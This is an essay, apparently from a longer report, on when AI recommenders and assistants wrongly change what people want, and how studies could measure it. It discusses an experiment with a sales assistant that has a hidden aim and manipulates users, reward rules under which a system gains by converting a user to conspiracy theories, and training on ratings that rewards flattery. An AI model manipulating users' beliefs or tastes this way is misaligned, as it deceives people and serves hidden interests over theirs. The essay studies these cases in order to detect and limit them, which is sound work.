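Perhaps the person whose taste changed should decide whether the change wronged her. Chilli eaters enjoy a burn that once hurt them, and most would presumably not want their childhood palate back. If the jazz listener is glad she came to like jazz, it may seem presumptuous for anyone else to call the change wrong.

An influence that changes a person's taste can also make her approve of the change. The philosopher Jon Elster examined this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when limited options shape them without the person noticing. He contrasted them with preferences that people deliberately cultivate to live well within their limits.

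A music service could cause the same thing. Suppose it drops most of its classical catalogue, and a listener who can no longer find her favourite pieces gradually decides that classical music is dull. A year later she says, truthfully, that she is happy with her taste. Her answer is no evidence that the change was good for her, because losing the music made her both dislike it and stop missing it.

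The experiment with hidden-aim assistants gives a rough idea of how little approval can reveal. For decisions about purchases, 97.5% of people found the neutral assistant helpful, and so did 86.8% of those who talked to the manipulative one without special tactics. Imagine meeting a user who had an equal chance of talking to either, and who reports that the assistant was helpful. The probability that she had the neutral one is

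97.5 / (97.5 + 86.8) ≈ 53%,

barely more than the 50% one would have guessed without asking her. (Calling an assistant helpful isn't quite the same as approving of a change in oneself, but both judgments come after the influence.)

Elster suggested checking what happens when the lost options return. If the classical catalogue comes back and the listener soon loves it again, her dislike was probably an adaptation to its absence. If she had come to prefer jazz by getting to know both, its return should make less difference. Easy reversal is therefore a warning sign here, although it looked reassuring when the question was how much harm a service could do.

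Researchers could also tell people how their tastes changed before asking for their approval. A listener might learn that her service promoted jazz because it paid lower royalties on those tracks. She could reasonably resent this and still love the music, so researchers would need to ask separately whether people approve of the taste and of the method. Even informed approval has limits, because a service could slowly persuade her that such methods don't matter.

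If an influence that changes someone's tastes also tends to make her content with the change, her regret about it deserves more weight than her contentment would.

### Approval beforehand

Asking people in advance avoids this problem, but they may not know what they are agreeing to. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that people can't properly imagine until they have them, such as tasting durian, a strong-smelling Asian fruit, for the first time. Having a child is a more significant example because it can also change what a person cares about most.

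Paul gives the example of a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say they love it and would never go back. But they now have a vampire's tastes. You can't rely on your own tastes either, because you don't know what being a vampire is like and your tastes would change if you became one. Your approval beforehand would therefore be uninformed, and any approval afterwards would, like your friends', come from tastes the change gave you.

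Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to find out what the new life would be like. This question suits a small experiment such as six weeks of classical music, because the listener can sample it first and stop at any time. It is less reassuring when the change slowly removes the person's wish to stop.

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes how someone can want a taste before having it. One student she discusses takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to value classical music. At first the student struggles to stay awake through a symphony and may promise herself chocolate for getting to the end. She can't yet say what is so good about the music, and she knows she is missing something. Callard argues that the student is still acting for a reason, though a provisional one that she expects to replace as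 she understands the music better. Someone who takes the class only for an easy grade doesn't have this kind of reason.

This partly answers Paul's worry. The student's approval is uninformed, but she has some idea of what she is aiming for and can notice whether she is getting closer. A recommender could help her as a teacher would, by suggesting an easier symphony or pointing out a theme. If a feed moved her towards classical music without her knowledge, she might come to like it as much, but she wouldn't have aspired to like it.

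A change in taste can be legitimate without aspiration, however. People come to love songs because a flatmate plays them, and children come to like daikon because it is their afternoon snack. Aspiration can also be exploited. Someone who wants to learn about wine may end up with a taste for whatever the shop running the course stocks most.

### Which tastes should a system serve?

These difficulties matter to engineers because they have to give a system something to maximise. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's changing preferences the system should maximise. They represent each possible state of mind as a different way of scoring events. Any rule for training the system then has to specify whether to use the scores of the person as she was, is, will be or might have been.

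Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him some turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old self if the system stops. Bob gives a round of conspiracy content a score of −100 as he is now and +100 once converted. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that adds up his scores at each moment over three rounds gets

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

by converting him, and so it will. A system that uses Bob's final tastes will do it even with one round, because the converted Bob will look back on that round and score it +100. This is approval afterwards, written as a training objective. A system that uses Bob's initial tastes leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his tastes, it will keep him one, even pulling him back if he changes his mind.

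The table gives the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Rule | Whose tastes count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any change is acceptable if she ends up liking it |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The system may hold her to tastes she would have outgrown |
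| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking only one step ahead | The system can still choose clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody judges to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgment |
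| Unambiguous desirability | Every set she could come to have, all of which must rate the system at least as good as doing nothing | A single objecting self can block everything |

A system that optimizes initial reward can still change a person's tastes, even though it ignores the later ones. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then finds that he hates it and is miserable, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still using his original tastes.

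Existing systems roughly follow some of these rules. Training a recommender to maximise total engagement resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Training a chatbot on ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it. This helps explain why such training can reward flattery.

Carroll and colleagues also observe that people can judge an influence differently when the story changes but the mathematics doesn't. Suppose the story is about jazz instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob dislikes jazz, hears some anyway and comes to love it. The scores could be the same in both stories, yet many people would call the influence harmful in the first and harmless or even kind in the second, so no rule based only on the scores can distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between a system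 so cautious that it does little and an ethical judgment about which influences are acceptable. They remain hopeful because people generally manage to help friends whose wishes change, without a theory of how to do it.

### What people want to want

People's views of their own tastes can help distinguish discovery from manipulation. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) criticise the penalty that Carroll and colleagues had earlier tested in simulation. The penalty discourages a system from moving tastes away from how they would develop under random recommendations, whether or not the user would welcome the change. Ashton and Franklin argue that to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, a system needs to know the user's meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about which preferences to have or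 how they may change.

A familiar example of a meta-preference is enjoying a film and wishing one didn't. Meta-preferences can also be about future tastes. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. Recommending mushroom dishes to him would go against his taste but serve his meta-preference. People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste through a course but not through an experiment she never heard about.

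Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn users about how an item might change their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about their tastes, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them confirm it or mark those viewings as exceptions. Spotify partly does this by letting users exclude plays from their taste profile.

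The warning would require a forecast that no service can yet make reliably, and few people would read a warning before every song. A more basic problem, which Ashton and Franklin acknowledge, is that a system could change the meta-preferences first. A service could persuade a listener that wanting to broaden her taste is snobbish, then narrow her taste with her full approval. Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, which would make this strategy slower but wouldn't rule it out.

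*Constructive Alignment* deals with this by having a system try to improve people's well-being within five constraints. The system should avoid setting a person's momentary wants against her deeper values, and she should endorse the result when she looks back. It should not move her preferences too far from a baseline or add to her factual errors. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. A system couldn't satisfy the other four constraints just by getting her to endorse the result.

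The limit on influence shows how much work remains. The proposal measures

gap at time t = distance between her expected tastes under the system and under the baseline,

and limits both the sum of these gaps and the size of each one. The limit on each gap is meant to control the speed of change, but as written it controls only the distance. Say that a liking for jazz runs from 0 to 1 and the limit is 0.2. A system could raise her liking by 0.2 overnight and stay within it, while one that added 0.01 a week would break it after 20 weeks. Limiting how much the gap grows each week would fix this. The formula also compares averages, so a system with an equal chance of making her love jazz or hate it could register no influence at all.

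The proposal leaves the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for others to choose. It includes the caveat that leaving people alone is an unsuitable baseline where their existing path involves addiction or other serious harm. Its main advantage over a single rule is that each ethical choice becomes a separate number or definition that people can debate.

### Three cases

The genre-exploration tool on Spotify passes most of the tests. Participants chose a genre they were curious about, knew that the playlists were meant to help them explore it, and could move the slider or stop listening. Some may have been aspiring in Callard's sense, though others may just have wanted the payment. The researchers set the slider's starting point without asking, but the effect of that choice soon faded. If anyone came to love classical music this way, the tool formed a new taste legitimately. The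 influence would not be legitimate if a streaming company ran the same tool and quietly favoured the tracks that cost it least to play, because listeners would have approved of exploring the genre but not of the company's reason for choosing the music.

The tests for manipulation give different results for the default feed on X, which led people to follow more conservative accounts. Users knew that an algorithm was choosing posts, but they couldn't easily see that it favoured activists. The experiment didn't show intent, which Susser and colleagues' definition requires, or that the posts misled anyone, which Noggle's test requires. Klenk's test would count the feed as manipulative because it selects posts for engagement. Users' approval doesn't settle the question, because staying on a default is weak evidence of consent and the feed partly caused each click on "follow".

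On this evidence, X was careless with its users' opinions, but calling its feed manipulative goes too far. The most troubling feature is that after users switch the algorithm off, they still follow the accounts it led them to. X could reduce that problem by listing those accounts and asking users which ones they want to keep.

The assistant with a hidden aim to sell fails nearly every test. It conceals its purpose, draws attention away from relevant facts, uses whatever tactics work and serves someone else's interest, and users never agreed to this. It might pass only the test of approval afterwards, because most people found it helpful, and this is a strong reason not to rely on that test alone. Telling users that the assistant earns a commission would end the concealment, but the assistant would still mislead them if it kept playing down the subscription's cost. The assistant mainly changes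 beliefs, so influence can be clearly manipulative without changing anyone's tastes.

### The law and company rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

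The law therefore requires harm as well as hidden influence and misled judgment. It doesn't always require intent, since the effect can be enough. But a service that secretly turned rock fans into jazz fans would almost certainly be legal under Article 5, because liking jazz does nobody significant harm. The sales assistant is a closer case. Selling a costly subscription to someone short of money might count as significant harm, but selling an overpriced fitness tracker to most people probably wouldn't, and those buyers would have to rely on consumer law.

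Slow influence is especially hard to detect. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) notes that the Act covers harms that accumulate over time but argues that it is unlikely to prevent those caused by months of conversation with a chatbot. Each exchange may seem insignificant while the series worsens someone's mental health. Krook also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI will protect them, citing evidence that such labels can deepen their trust. The EU's Digital Services Act may matter more for feeds. It bars platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users and requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommender option that doesn't rely on profiling.

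AI companies' own rules apply to conduct far too minor for Article 5. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out. It also says that people's reliance on Claude should be the kind they would endorse on reflection. That standard is sensible but open to Elster's objection, because months of talking to Claude could affect what a person endorses.

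OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told models never to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, which include honesty and transparency, and human agency.

Both companies' rules would forbid what the hidden-aim assistant does. They are less clear about an assistant that talks enthusiastically about jazz every evening because the listener enjoys it. Everything it tells her could be true and relevant, and she could know exactly what it was doing. After a year her taste might have changed a good deal, and whether that was a problem would depend mostly on whether she had wanted it to change.

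## How to measure whether an AI system is changing what people want

An assistant that talks about jazz every evening could change a listener's taste, her beliefs about jazz or only what is in her queue. The experiments on films, podcasts, feeds and chatbots each addressed only some of these possibilities, but a single study could address most of them. Suppose a music service has an assistant that recommends tracks and explains its choices, and researchers have two months to test it and two more to follow people afterwards. The same design would work for an assistant that recommends books or articles, with opening pages in place of tracks.

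### Before anyone uses the assistant

The assistant will recommend different music to different people, so the researchers first need to know which way it would push each of them. They run it on every participant's listening history, including the histories of people who will never use it, and record the style it recommends most often among those the person seldom plays. This is the person's target style, which for our listener is jazz. Fixing the targets and publishing the plan in advance stops researchers from searching 200 genres afterwards for one where people's tastes happened to change.

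Each participant then hears 40 pairs of unfamiliar, unlabelled excerpts. In each pair, one is from her target style and the other from a style the assistant rarely recommends to her, and she picks the one she would rather keep listening to. If our listener picks jazz 16 times, her score is 40%. The researchers use these scores to correct for any differences between the groups at the start. Later tests use new excerpts, so people can't favour a track just because they recognise it.

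Taking the test could change people's preferences, as it may have for the Danish children who tasted daikon only when researchers tested them. Researchers can check for this by excusing a random quarter of participants from the first test and comparing their later scores with everyone else's.

### Three groups of people and three groups of tracks

The researchers randomly assign people to the assistant, a neutral version or no assistant. The neutral version has the same voice and talks for as long, but picks its tracks at random from a broad pool. Comparing the assistant group with the group that has no assistant rules out the new partner and the film soundtrack as explanations, since these should affect both groups equally. Comparing the assistant group with the neutral group rules out the extra time people spend listening to music and talking about it. Random recommendations also influence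 people, as the simulations showed, so the researchers should report both comparisons.

Researchers also have to decide whether the assistant may keep learning about its users. During the MovieLens experiment, Aridor and colleagues did not use new information to update the site's recommendations for unseen films. Stopping the assistant's updates in the same way would rule out the system's learning as the only explanation for a lasting change in listening. But it would also remove the feedback loop that may matter most in real use, so it would be better to stop the updates for only half of the people with the assistant.

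For people who have the assistant, the researchers also randomise tracks, much as MovieLens did with films. Of every three tracks the assistant would have recommended, it recommends one with reasons, plays one without comment and holds one back. If the listener comes to like the uncommented tracks as much as the recommended ones, hearing them was probably enough, and the assistant's arguments added little. Only comparing people who have the assistant with people who don't can reveal a general liking for jazz.

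The researchers could measure beliefs separately from preferences by asking people the MovieLens survey's questions about tracks described to them, along with factual questions such as what share of jazz features long saxophone solos. Before the final preference test, they would give everyone the same short introduction to both styles. If the groups still chose differently between unlabelled tracks, a difference in what they know about jazz would be an unlikely explanation. The belief questions may make people curious about jazz, so only a random half of each group should answer them.

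### Choices with consequences

People can say they like jazz to please a researcher, or choose carelessly because nothing depends on the answer. To make the choices matter, the researchers select one of the 40 pairs at random after the test and play the participant 20 more minutes of whatever she picked. They do this on their own website, where she has no queue, saved playlist or history. They could also offer her either a ticket to a jazz concert or its price in cash. This would show whether the change matters to her outside the study, though her choice would also depend on what she knows about the band.

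Asking people what they want can give different results from observing what they will give up time to do. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions behaved like a friend seeking a relationship and others were cold and formal. People who talked to the friendly versions ended up reporting a stronger wish for future AI companionship, by 5.8 points out of 100. At the end, participants could give up extra time to say goodbye to the AI. Overall, 44% did, but the rates for the friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly. People may say goodbye partly out of politeness, so this result doesn't show that the stated wishes were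 false, but it is a reason for studies to measure both stated wishes and choices.

Another approach is to let people choose what to use next. In experiments described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers then ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI that randomly assigned people to daily personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with an AI. Choosing a partner is closer to everyday behaviour than giving a rating, but even one conversation teaches people what an AI is like. Unless researchers separately ask people about their beliefs about AI, a new preference for it could just be a better-informed choice.

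### Taking the assistant away

After two months, the researchers remove the assistant and any playlists and follows it led to, then wait eight weeks before repeating the preference test with new tracks. This washout period rules out a passing mood, having heard jazz that morning, or a queue that still plays it as the reason for a change in preference.

A follow-up survey doesn't always isolate the lasting effect of an intervention, because the groups may still differ in how much they use AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations during the study and 0.16 two weeks after it. At the follow-up, everyone was free to use AI again, but the two-week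 group reported using it less, though the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. The effect on loneliness may have lasted because the two-week group was still using less AI.

That trial tested only the effect of stopping. On X, switching the algorithm on changed opinions while switching it off did not, so the music study should test both starting and stopping. A random group of people who have never used the assistant would start using it while the rest wait, and a random group of long-time users would stop while the rest carry on. The new users would also lose the assistant during the washout, which would show whether the change in them persists after they stop, as it seems to in long-time users.

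A study needs fewer participants if each person tries both versions of the assistant, but what they learn from one may carry over to the other. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), which compares two ways of starting a conversation about a feed, gives this as a reason to use separate groups. Once an AI has pointed out someone's filter bubble, they can't forget it before trying the other version. Trials in which people start using AI may also get harder to run. Zhao and colleagues note that people who don't use AI are becoming scarce, and those who remain may be unusual.

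### How many people the study needs

Small effects require large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, researchers need

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain. An effect of 0.12, the size of the shift in opinions on X, needs 15.7 / 0.0144 ≈ 1,090 people per group.

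If 20% of people drop out, the researchers have to divide the required number of participants by 0.8. Imperfect compliance raises that number more. Suppose 90% of the people assigned to the assistant use it, but so do 10% of those assigned to go without. The difference in use is only 80 percentage points, so an effect of 0.12 would be measured as 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096, and the required number rises by a factor of 1 / 0.8² ≈ 1.56.

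| True effect | Everyone stays and complies | 20% drop out | 80-point difference in use | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 174 | 218 | 273 | 341 |
| 0.12 | 1,090 | 1,360 | 1,700 | 2,130 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 7,850 | 9,810 | 12,270 |

Adjusting for people's scores on the first preference test reduces the number of participants needed. If scores before and after have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies that number by 1 − r², which is about a half when r is 0.7. The washout increases the number. If half of a 0.12 effect fades within eight weeks, the researchers need four times as many people to detect the remaining 0.06.

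Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias that arises when different kinds of people drop out of each group. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 86% of the two-week group finished the last survey of the main study but only 74% of the one-day group did, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the other only $5.71. Suppose that giving up AI had no effect, but that the extra people who stayed in the two-week group were 0.5 standard deviations less lonely than everyone else. They would make up about 14% of those who finished, so the group would seem less lonely by 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07 standard deviations, not far from the 0.10 reported. Adjusting for loneliness at the start should remove much of this bias, and the researchers got similar estimates when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out.

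Their trial was also small for the effect it found. They planned to detect an effect of 0.3 and had just over 300 people per group. By the formula above, detecting the 0.10 they found takes about 1,570 per group. Repeated surveys made up for some of the shortfall, but a larger trial could easily produce a different figure.

Researchers should usually compare people by the group they were assigned to, including those who didn't comply, because people who keep using a music assistant for two months are probably the ones who like what it plays. To estimate the effect of using the assistant, they can then divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in the share of people who used it (0.096 / 0.8 = 0.12).

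### Whether people would accept the change

If the study finds that the assistant shifted people towards their target styles, researchers would still want to know whether the influence was acceptable. They can collect evidence on that too, although a company could game each measure.

In a disclosure test, the researchers tell a random half of each group which styles the assistant favours and why, then repeat the preference test. If the effect is 0.12 among people who don't know and 0.04 among people who do, two-thirds of it depended on their not knowing. Comparing two effects takes many more people than measuring one. Detecting that 0.08 difference would require about 31.4 / 0.08² ≈ 4,900 people in each of four groups. A company could pass the test by writing a disclosure so vague or reassuring that nobody reacts to it, so outsiders should write it and check that people have understood. People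 may also turn against jazz because they resent being steered, which would make a harmless influence look bad. And some manipulative influences, such as open temptation, still work when people know about them.

Researchers can ask for approval beforehand by describing the likely change: "After two months, people like you choose jazz somewhat more often." Many people will say yes to anything that sounds broadening, and a company can word its description to exploit this. Researchers can check for this problem by describing the opposite change to a random half of participants. If 70% approve of moving towards jazz and 68% approve of moving away from it, we learn very little from their approval. Another limitation is that participants have to judge a taste they have never had.

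People's approval of a change in their tastes after it has happened has the opposite weakness, because the influence may have produced the approval. Companies can inflate it further by asking just after a song the user enjoyed, or by asking only people who still use the product. Researchers should survey everyone assigned to the assistant, including those who quit, and ask separately whether they approve of their new taste and of how it came about. People in the neutral group should answer the same questions about changes in their own tastes, since people may be content with almost any recent change in themselves.

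The people who had no assistant can also act as judges, because random assignment makes them resemble what the users would have been without the assistant. They could compare pairs of anonymous listening profiles, one from before the assistant and one from after, and say which they would rather have, without knowing which came first. If 80% of users approve of their new tastes and only 40% of these judges would choose them, the assistant may have created the approval, or the users may have learned to hear something in jazz that the judges can't yet hear. The judges may also favour whatever resembles their own listening, and a company could sway them by choosing which tracks represent each profile.

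A last measure is how easily people can return to their old tastes. After the washout, the researchers offer everyone their old playlists and an account restored to its state before the study. They then track how much of the shift remains among people who said they wanted to return. A company could score well on this measure by offering a prominent reset button while keeping the old data, so that the assistant soon relearns the same habits. Counting everyone would create a bias in the other direction, because people who are happy with their new taste won't try to return and would be counted as unable to. Asking a random group to spend a week with their old music would help separate people who can't go back from people who don't want to.

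Measuring liking and wanting separately over time also helps. In the experiment with friendly and cold chatbots, people initially rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet sadness at the end of conversations rose faster among people who had the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. About 25% would fall in that category if each measure rose or fell at random, so the 23% figure alone is weak evidence of an effect. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. It implies one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, though the statistical test looked for a change in only one direction.

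### When everyone uses the same assistant

As with the feeds on Facebook, a trial of individuals can miss effects that reach both groups, for example through friends' playlists or through musicians who write what the assistant tends to recommend. Suppose, for illustration, that using the assistant moves a person 0.05 standard deviations towards some style, and living among its users moves everyone another 0.10. The trial would show only the 0.05 difference between the groups, although users have moved 0.15 compared with a world without the assistant.

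To capture the shared part, researchers have to randomise whole groups, such as schools or towns. Music Lab did this on a small scale with its eight separate worlds. The drawback is that people in the same town resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. The required number of people rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of people measured per town and ρ is the share of the variation in taste that lies between towns. With 100 people per town and ρ at 0.02, the factor is 2.98. Detecting an effect of 0.12 then takes about 3,250 people in 33 towns on each side, instead of 1,090 people. Measuring more people per town soon stops helping. Even with a million in each, the study would need 22 towns per side.

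Researchers can also vary the share of people in each town who get the assistant. They might randomly assign towns to have none, half or nearly all of their volunteers use it, and then choose the users in each town at random. If people without the assistant want different things in towns with many users than in towns with none, the influence has spread through friends or local culture.

The average can also stay the same while a culture becomes more uniform. If jazz fans move towards pop and pop fans towards jazz, the average taste hardly changes, but people become more alike. The study should therefore record how much tastes vary within each town, as well as which way they moved.

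Towns are still too small to reveal some effects. A songwriter in Nashville writes for listeners everywhere, so giving 33 towns a new assistant won't change her incentives. A company could come closer to measuring these effects by releasing the assistant country by country in a random order, but there are few countries, they differ enormously, and the music might take years to change.

### Who can run such studies

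Platforms can do this most easily. The Netflix experiment in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* had eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as unscripted shows or films. By the formula above, comparing groups of that size could detect an effect of 0.004 standard deviations. The short-video experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* lasted just over a week, and the researchers tracked 200,000 of its users before, during and after it. But these experiments recorded viewing and app use, which can change without any change in taste. To measure taste, a platform would have to add blind choices and questions about beliefs for a sample of users. Platforms also have little reason to publish results that make them look bad.

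Independent researchers can use browser extensions without asking the platform. Zhao and colleagues' extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome and also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts, which showed messages sent from a phone. For other assistants on a phone, the researchers had to rely on what participants told them. They recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which leaves out the most attached users. At their rates of $22.25 for the surveys and $80 for two weeks without AI, a single group of 2,130 people would cost about $218,000. An extension can block an assistant or reorder a page, but it can't easily supply a neutral version of someone else's product. Researchers who need a neutral version can build one on an open model, as was done for the friendly and cold chatbots, but it will be weaker than the assistants most people use.

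In the European Union, researchers may also be able to get data from the companies under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes one route for public data and another through which vetted researchers can request non-public data, such as logs of what people saw. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what vetted researchers can request, including individuals' exposure histories, the data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests, in which companies randomly show users different versions of a feature. Companies can't automatically refuse requests on commercial grounds.

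The A/B tests are the most useful of these for studying taste. Article 40 doesn't let researchers make a company run a new experiment, but companies have already randomised their users many times. If a past test gave some users far more of one genre, researchers could request listening data for everyone in the test from the months after it ended, which would serve as a washout period. The data still wouldn't measure users' beliefs or what they would choose from unlabelled tracks.

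So far the route to non-public data has produced very little. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had succeeded by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Applicants must work at a research institution, have no commercial interests in the matter, meet strict security standards and apply separately for each platform. The catalogues in which companies are supposed to describe their data are still superficial. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) use their own rejected application to advise others.

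The law has only just begun to cover AI assistants. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, its first designation of an AI chatbot, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Even then, vetted researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks". These include harm to elections, civic discourse, fundamental rights, and physical and mental well-being, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). A study of whether ChatGPT changes the kind of news people want to read could probably qualify, but it would be much harder to argue that a change in musical taste is a systemic risk.
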